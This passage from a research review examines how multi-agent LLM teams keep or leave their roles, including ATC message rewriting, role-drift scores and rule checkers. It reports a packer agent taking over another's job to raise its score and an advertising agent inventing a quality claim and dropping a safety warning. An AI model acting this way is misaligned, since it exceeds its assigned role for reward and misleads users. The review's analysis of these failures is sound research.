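The researchers argue that an orchestrator keeps errors from spreading. They estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures, which they call "error amplification", at 4.4 for central teams and 7.8 for decentralised ones. But by the success rates above, central teams failed on 53.7% of tasks and decentralised teams on 52.3%, so lower error amplification didn't mean fewer failed tasks.

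The success rate fell to its lowest, 37.0%, when agents worked separately without an orchestrator and a program only joined their answers. An orchestrator has to read the workers' results and resolve the contradictions, as Anthropic's lead agent does.

Kim and colleagues measured success, cost and overlap, but not whether agents kept to their roles. Work overlapped less in centralised teams (0.41) than in teams that debated (0.50). Agents in a debate are supposed to address the same question, so their greater overlap isn't evidence that they took over each other's jobs.

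### When workers do each other's jobs

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring roles. An allocator agent divided a market report on a new coffee shop among three workers. In one layout, the workers read only their assignments, and in the other they also read the user's request. GPT-5 scored the duplicated work from 1 to 10, with three runs for each combination of layout and request.

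When the request was clear and named three sections, duplication averaged 2.7 whether workers saw only their assignments or the request as well. When it was vaguer, duplication averaged 4.3 with assignments alone and 7.0 with both. This suggests that copying the user's request to every worker, which Yan had already called insufficient, can make it less clear who should do what.

The most open-ended request caused less duplication than the middle one in both layouts, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. The middle request was for an analysis of competitors and for pricing ideas based on it. That made two jobs for three workers, but the allocator gave work to all three, although its instructions allowed it to leave one idle. The second job also depended on the first, but the workers all wrote at the same time, so an agent working on prices had to study the competitors again.

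The duplication score doesn't distinguish the allocator's mistakes from the workers'. If the allocator gave two workers the same job, the score would be high even if both kept to their roles.

A second experiment did count how often agents departed from their roles. A picker agent fetched goods in a warehouse and a packer agent shipped them. Agents earned ten points for each completed operation and lost a tenth of a point for each idle second. The packer was faster, so it often had to wait. It did some of the picker's work in nine of ten runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never on GPT-4o mini. One packer reasoned that doing the picker's work "deviates from standard procedure" but would improve its score.

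The two agents exchanged no messages and saw only the state of the warehouse, each agent's last action and the scores, so the packer can't have started picking by imitating the picker's writing. The points gave it a reason to leave its role, and separate contexts don't remove that incentive. The experiment also made leaving easy, because the prompts named the agents' roles but didn't tell them to stick to those roles, and the software allowed either agent to do either job. A designer could prevent this by leaving the picking tool out of the packer's set.

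### What a hand-off loses

In another test by Huang and colleagues, an engineer agent summarised a product report, a designer agent turned the summary into an advertisement, and a manager agent polished it. The designer and manager each read only the previous agent's text, not the report. One report described a phone that was unsuitable for beaches or pools and whose 10x digital zoom reduced picture quality. The engineer kept both facts. The designer dropped the warning about water and promised zoom "without fear of losing quality", and the manager left that claim in.

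Across five products, GPT-5's average distortion ratings ranged from 5.7 to 7.3 out of 10. Of 61 changes, 32 were omissions and 24 were exaggerations. These figures measure accuracy, but the agents were arguably playing their roles well, since advertisements are expected to be enthusiastic. The researchers didn't test a version in which the manager could read the original report, so we can't tell how much of the distortion came from the missing context.

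Strict roles can also stop an agent from asking a necessary question. When a user who wanted to visit "Springfield" wrote directly to GPT-4o, it asked which Springfield. When GPT-4o was the planner for a team of booking agents, it picked one itself and planned the trip in all three runs. The planner had read the user's own words, but its role was to produce a plan, and its prompt didn't mention asking questions. The booking agents then received an itinerary with the city already chosen.

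### A controller that chooses who speaks

An orchestrator can also decide which agents take part in each turn of a conversation. *A Safety-Aware Role-Orchestrated Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Behavioral Health Communication Simulation* (Cho, 2026) describes such a system for supportive conversations. If a person expresses distress, the controller tends to activate an "Empathizer". If the person talks about taking action, it may activate a "Planner" and a "Motivator". At every turn, a "Director" combines the agents' contributions into one reply, and a safety agent checks it.

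The agents' contexts are only partly separate. Each role agent reads up to three of the person's earlier messages and some recent output from other agents, filtered for relevance to its role. Cho had found that the dialogue became fragmented when agents didn't refer to each other's contributions.

This study did score role-keeping, using GPT-4 Turbo to rate how well 50 responses fitted their roles. The average was 4.6 out of 5 for the Planner and 5.0 for every other agent. But GPT-4 Turbo also gave every agent a perfect score for coherence, so its ratings may be inflated. Cho didn't compare these scores with those of the same agents without a controller. The human side of each conversation came from recorded interviews with seven participants, so nobody could react to the agents or draw them out of their roles.

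Cho also compared the agents' vocabularies by dividing the number of different words each used by its total number of words. This gave 0.24 for the agent that helped people reframe their thoughts and 0.07 for the Director. The ratio falls as an agent writes more, because it has to reuse common words. The Director ran 1,370 times and the reframing agent ran rarely, so the gap may reflect how much they wrote rather than a difference in voice. The system combines the agents' work into a single reply, so the person doesn't hear separate voices even though the agents have separate functions.

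### Agents that have to talk

A buyer agent and a hotel agent can't work in isolation, because they have to exchange messages to negotiate. The buyer's designer could still divide the buyer's side between two agents. One would talk to the hotel, and the other would see only the client's instructions and the proposed terms, and decide whether to accept. Since the second agent never reads the hotel's messages, it can't imitate their warm tone.

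The first agent may leave out an important detail, such as a cancellation fee. Anthropic tested how well groups of four agents combine facts that only some of them know. Groups running on its Mythos 5 model chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In the negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied in 2026, dividing one side's work among four agents also lowered scores. A designer who divides work this way should therefore use only two agents and give the second one the hotel's exact terms instead of a summary.

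## The ATC study: checking each message against its role, and a comparison of techniques

A second agent on the buyer's side could reject a bad deal, but by then the first agent may have spent several messages talking like hotel staff. Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), which Maliha and colleagues published in November 2026, instead examines each message before any other agent reads it and has a model rewrite it to fit the sender's role. The researchers compared ATC with several simpler techniques on the same tasks, using the same role prompts and tools.

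### Role contracts

ATC gives each agent a role contract, a list of what the agent must and must not do. A verifier's contract might require it to check claims against evidence and forbid it from assigning work. The idea comes from software engineering, where a contract sets out the duties of one component of a program. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) also applies the idea to business agents, with a contract that accepts any of several valid outcomes.

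Each message goes through five steps:

1. An embedding model turns the proposed message and its context into a vector, z, of length 1.
2. The program scores how far z departs from the agent's role.
3. It calculates a target vector that fits the role better.
4. A model rewrites the message to suit the role, the contract and the target.
5. The program scores the new version and releases it.

The published ATC algorithm rewrites every message, however good its first score, and releases the rewrite even if it scores poorly. A "gated" version uses less computation because it rewrites only messages that score above a threshold.

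### Role-drift energy

The score, called role-drift energy, has four parts. Two of them depend on role spaces, sets of directions that the researchers derive from each role's description and from examples of good messages.

- **Out-of-role deviation** is the part of the message that lies outside the agent's own role space.
- **Leakage** is the part that lies inside the space covered by all the other roles.
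- **Speech-act violations** are acts the role doesn't allow, such as delegating. A classifier gives each act a confidence from 0 to 1, and the program adds up the confidences for the forbidden ones.
- **Contract breaches** are forbidden things the agent did plus required things it failed to do.

If Pz is the part of z inside the agent's own role space and Qz is the part inside the other roles' space, then:

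D_out = |z − Pz|²

D_leak = |Qz|²

energy = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 × D_speech + 0.75 × D_contract

The target is the vector z′ in the agent's own role space that minimises

|z′ − z|² + λ|Qz′|²

The first term keeps the target close to the original message, and the second steers it away from other roles. The researchers set λ, which controls the balance, to 0.5. If the columns of a matrix U are the directions of the agent's role, the solution is:

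target = U(UᵀU + λUᵀQU)⁺Uᵀz

The ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that still works when some of the directions overlap.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a team has only a verifier and a planner. The verifier's role is the direction (0, 1) and the planner's is (0.6, 0.8). The directions are fairly close because both jobs involve reasoning about a plan. The verifier proposes the message "Search the contracts first, then ask the executor to file the request", which has the vector (0.8, 0.6).

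D_out = 0.8² = 0.64

D_leak = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8)² = 0.96² ≈ 0.92

If the classifier labels the message as delegation with 90% confidence, and the contract forbids delegation, the energy is 0.64 + 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.76. In the pilot, messages that stayed in role averaged 0.36, and messages that broke role averaged 1.47.

The verifier part of the message is 0.6, and the overlap between the two directions is 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the correction reduces the verifier part to:

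0.6 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.8²) = 0.6 / 1.32 ≈ 0.45

The target is therefore (0, 0.45). With λ = 0 it would be (0, 0.6), which points in the same direction, so here λ only shortens the target. A rewritten message can't match its length, because the embedding model gives every message a length of 1. In the real system each role has up to 16 directions, and λ can also change where the target points.

A perfect verifier message, (0, 1), would still have a leakage of 0.8² = 0.64. If we added a third role with its own direction, that direction and the planner's would together cover the plane, and every message would have a leakage of 1. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the effect is milder, but agents with similar jobs will still get some leakage for doing their own work. The buyer and hotel agents would have this problem, since both have to talk about rooms, prices and breakfast.

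Maliha and colleagues also don't make clear how the target affects the rewriting. Most closed models accept text, not vectors, and they say only that such a model can do a "role-constrained revision". Much of ATC's benefit could come from showing a model the contract and asking it to revise the message.

### Eight approaches on the same tasks

The main tasks come from EntCollabBench, which Yu, Wang and colleagues built to test teamwork in a simulated company (*Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, 2026). A typical task is to record an incident, update a personnel case and email the people involved. The original company has 11 agents in six departments. Maliha and colleagues replaced them with up to 12 roles of their own, including a planner, a retriever, a verifier, a critic and an executor.

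In their hardest setting, 12 agents ran on at least five families of models. An automated judge decided whether each message fitted its sender's role, and the share that did is the role consistency:

| Technique | Role consistency | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no team | 65.8% | 55.1% | – | – |
| Role prompts only | 67.4% | 59.2% | 116,000 | 24.3 |
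| Role field in each message | 72.6% | 62.9% | 100,200 | 24.8 |
| Organised memory | 72.1% | 65.7% | 137,500 | 31.2 |
| Activation steering, first method | 74.8% | 64.1% | 119,800 | 27.1 |
| Activation steering, second method | 76.6% | 66.3% | 121,400 | 29.3 |
| Fixed workflow | 78.2% | 66.8% | 126,200 | 28.5 |
| ATC | 93.5% | 76.4% | 132,800 | 32.4 |

The fixed workflow prescribes who speaks when, as MetaGPT does. The two steering methods push a model's internal activations towards examples of in-role behaviour.

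On these figures, ATC cut the share of out-of-role messages from 32.6% to 6.5%. The role field reduced it much less but added almost no overhead. It even used fewer tokens than role prompts alone, which is odd because it adds text to every message. A designer could easily combine the role field with a fixed workflow, but the study didn't test this.

Agents completed more tasks with the memory system than with the role field, but their role consistency was slightly lower. So task completion and role consistency are partly separate here too.

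With role prompts alone, consistency was 72.6% for ten agents on one model, 69.7% for ten agents on mixed models, and 67.4% for 12 agents on mixed models. The drop from the first team to the second was 2.9 points on each of the study's three sets of tasks. Maliha and colleagues attribute this drop to differences in how model families follow instructions and communicate. Some of the added models may instead be worse at keeping a role. Running a same-model team on each of them would test this. With ATC, consistency rose slightly across the three teams, from 91.8% to 93.5%.

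### How much the scores prove

ATC also lowered average role-drift energy from 0.41 to 0.11. As with the Berlin monitor, this is weak evidence of success, because ATC rewrites messages to reduce two of the main components of that energy.

A training experiment shows how far such a score can depart from behaviour. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, worked with ChatDev's chief executive and chief product officer on two small models. Their "role clarity" score compares the vector of what each agent wrote with the vectors of all the role descriptions. They trained the agents on conversations in which both had kept their roles, and then measured how often an agent overstepped its role at least once in ten turns:

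| Model and training | Cases with overstepping | Role clarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 46.4% | 0.53 |
| Trained on good conversations | 10.6% | 0.52 |
| Also trained to raise the score | 8.4% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Trained on good conversations | 0.0% | 0.53 |
| Also trained to raise the score | 0.2% | 0.85 |

Good examples removed most of the overstepping but barely changed the vector score. Training on the score then raised it a great deal, with almost no further change in overstepping. Zhou and colleagues selected the good conversations by a required closing marker, so the agents may partly have learned to write the marker. Even so, the vector score can clearly improve without the agents keeping to their roles any better.

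Role consistency is a more direct measure than energy, but Maliha and colleagues don't name the judge or report checking its scores against human judgments. The judge also gave the single agent a score of 65.8%. An agent working alone has no teammate's job to take over, so it isn't clear what role the judge compared its messages with.

The rewritten messages may also be easy to mistake for good work. In one example, a verifier had started planning, and ATC changed its message to "The proposed plan requires verification", followed by a promise to check the evidence. A judge could reasonably mark that as in role, even though the verifier hasn't verified anything. CAMEL's designers had to discourage the same kind of empty promise.

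The other printed examples are more convincing. An executor was about to mark a request as approved but instead waited for the verifier to confirm it. A memory-writer had recommended option B because it was cheaper but instead recorded only that option B had the lowest cost.

The roles are also unusually narrow. The team has both a verifier and a critic, and separate agents for reading and writing memory. A critic that checks a fact is arguably doing the verifier's job, which may help explain why the judge found nearly a third of messages out of role when agents had only prompts.

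All of these roles are functions, so the study provides no evidence about voice. Having one model rewrite all the agents' messages could make them sound more alike.

### Did the tasks go better?

The number of completed tasks is the best evidence for ATC because it doesn't depend on the role judge. Yu and colleagues score a task by what the agents did and how the company's databases changed. Three model judges vote on the result, and their verdicts matched human ones in 97 of 100 cases.

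ATC's task completion rate was 17.2 points higher than that of role prompts and 9.6 points higher than that of the fixed workflow. If the researchers used all 200 EntCollabBench tasks of this kind, a single run would have a margin of error of about nine points for each difference. They averaged three runs, which narrows the margin somewhat, but they don't report the spread between runs. ATC's lead over role prompts is too large to be luck, but its lead over the fixed workflow is less certain.

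ATC also gives every message a second draft, which could improve the work whether or not it helps agents stay in their roles. The study lacks a fair control, in which the same model would revise each message for clarity and accuracy with no mention of roles.

The agents were probably well behind the best models of 2026. ATC raised the mixed 12-agent team's success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 30.7% to 44.2%, but the top score had reached 80.9% by February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark because OpenAI had found that some of the tests rejected correct repairs and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Stronger models might keep their roles better without help, which would leave ATC less to fix.

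### Taking ATC apart

The researchers removed one part of ATC at a time, again with the mixed team of 12:

| Removed part | Role consistency | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech-act check | 87.5% | 72.1% |
| Contract check | 86.8% | 71.6% |
| Leakage penalty | 84.3% | 70.4% |
| Rewriting | 82.9% | 69.7% |
| Role-space score | 80.1% | 68.2% |

Every part seems to help, but the 82.9% consistency without rewriting is hard to explain. If ATC scores a message and then releases it unchanged, the other agents read what they would have read with role prompts alone, so consistency should be about 67%. Perhaps this version blocked bad messages or changed them in some other way.

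Another comparison includes a "hard role reminder", with 72.6% role consistency, 62.9% task success and an energy of 0.35. All three figures match those for the role field exactly. The two are probably the same runs under different names, so the study adds nothing to what the Berlin experiment found about reminders.

Correcting too strongly did some harm. Role consistency rose from 86.1% to 93.5% as λ rose from 0 to 0.5, but fell to 90.8% at λ = 2. In an audit of 100 messages where two roles legitimately overlapped, the researchers reported harmful changes in 5.6% of cases at λ = 0.5 and 18.4% at λ = 2. Neither figure can be a simple count out of 100, so they may be averages.

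### What checking costs

ATC takes 33% longer than role prompts alone and uses 14% more tokens, according to the published figures. The actual overhead may be higher. Role prompts alone used 12.4 model calls per task, and rewriting every message should raise that to about 25, but ATC reportedly used only 15.2. This could be because its teams finished in about eight messages instead of 12, or because the count leaves out some of the rewriting.

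Most of the 132,800 tokens must be text the models read. The researchers describe the tokens as "generated", but they capped each message at 512 tokens, so 15.2 calls could produce at most about 7,800.

Maliha and colleagues present role drift as a problem of long conversations. But 12 calls among 12 agents is about one message each, so these tasks gave each agent little time to drift.

The gated version of ATC, which rewrites only messages with an energy above 0.5, looks like the better tradeoff. It rewrote 24.7% of messages and reached a role consistency of 85.1%, achieving about two-thirds of the full system's gain over role prompts.

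However, the baseline for that gain is uncertain. In the ablations, ATC without correction scores the same as role prompts, but the gating experiment uses the fixed workflow as the version without rewriting. If ATC runs on top of a fixed workflow, checking messages accounts for about 15 of its 26 points.

### Pushing agents out of their roles

The stress tests are closer to what happened to the invented buyer, because something actively pushes an agent out of its role. In the first test, an agent receives a request to do another agent's job. In the second, a correct result passes through an agent with no authority to act on it. In the third, a late change to an earlier decision alters who should do what. The figures are tasks completed:

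| Technique | No disruption | Another agent's job | Wrong authority | Late change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2% | 42.5% | 39.8% | 44.1% |
| Role field | 62.9% | 49.3% | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| Fixed workflow | 66.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| ATC | 76.4% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 72.1% |

Disruption lowered scores by 15 to 19 points for the teams with only role prompts, 8 to 12 for the fixed workflow and 4 to 8 for ATC. This is good evidence that some check on roles helps a team withstand disruption. But each task had only one disruption, and the agents were all on the same side, whereas a hotel agent would try to sway the buyer in every message.

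### Permissions and fixed rules

Some oversteps can be prevented without a message checker. In the original EntCollabBench, every agent has its own identity for each computer system, and the server rejects any action the agent isn't allowed to take. For example, an executor without access to the approval records can't change them, whatever it writes.

Permissions can't make an agent hand work over, though. In one task, an agent running on Qwen 3.5 122B correctly sent an email and created a calendar entry, but then tried to update a personnel article itself instead of asking the knowledge specialist. It didn't have the tools, so the update never happened. The knowledge specialist succeeded in 64.4% of cases when it started the task, but in only 34.4% when the personnel agent did. Yu and colleagues found that agents earlier in the task often forgot the hand-off or passed on incomplete instructions.

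*Maat*, from September 2026, checks these hand-offs with fixed rules and no language model. For example, if a pricing agent passes on a 40% discount and the customer's contract allows only 10%, the program stops the work before anyone sends an invoice. The same hand-off always gets the same verdict, and a designer can read the rule behind it.

The rules can still be wrong. In 522 trials across six simulated workflows, all on Claude Haiku 4.5, *Maat* stopped the work 94 times, and 35 of those stops were false alarms. Some happened because a patient correctly reported no allergies and the program treated the empty field as missing information. The first version of the study counted many false alarms as successes. The corrected version counts them as failed work, and the checked teams then score below the unchecked ones in four of the six workflows. The trials mainly tested the program's other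 rules, so they provide little evidence about its role check.

*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) combines contracts with structured messages and a staged process, and reports up to 69.6% fewer failures in small programming tasks. That figure counts failures of every kind and reflects all three changes together, so the contracts' contribution is unknown.

A fixed rule is enough to keep the buyer agent within its client's price limit. Catching "We'd be delighted to add breakfast" requires a check more like ATC, because the sentence breaks no numerical limit and is wrong only because the buyer wrote it. The buyer's designer would also have to run that check on the buyer's own messages, since the hotel has no reason to keep the buyer in its role.
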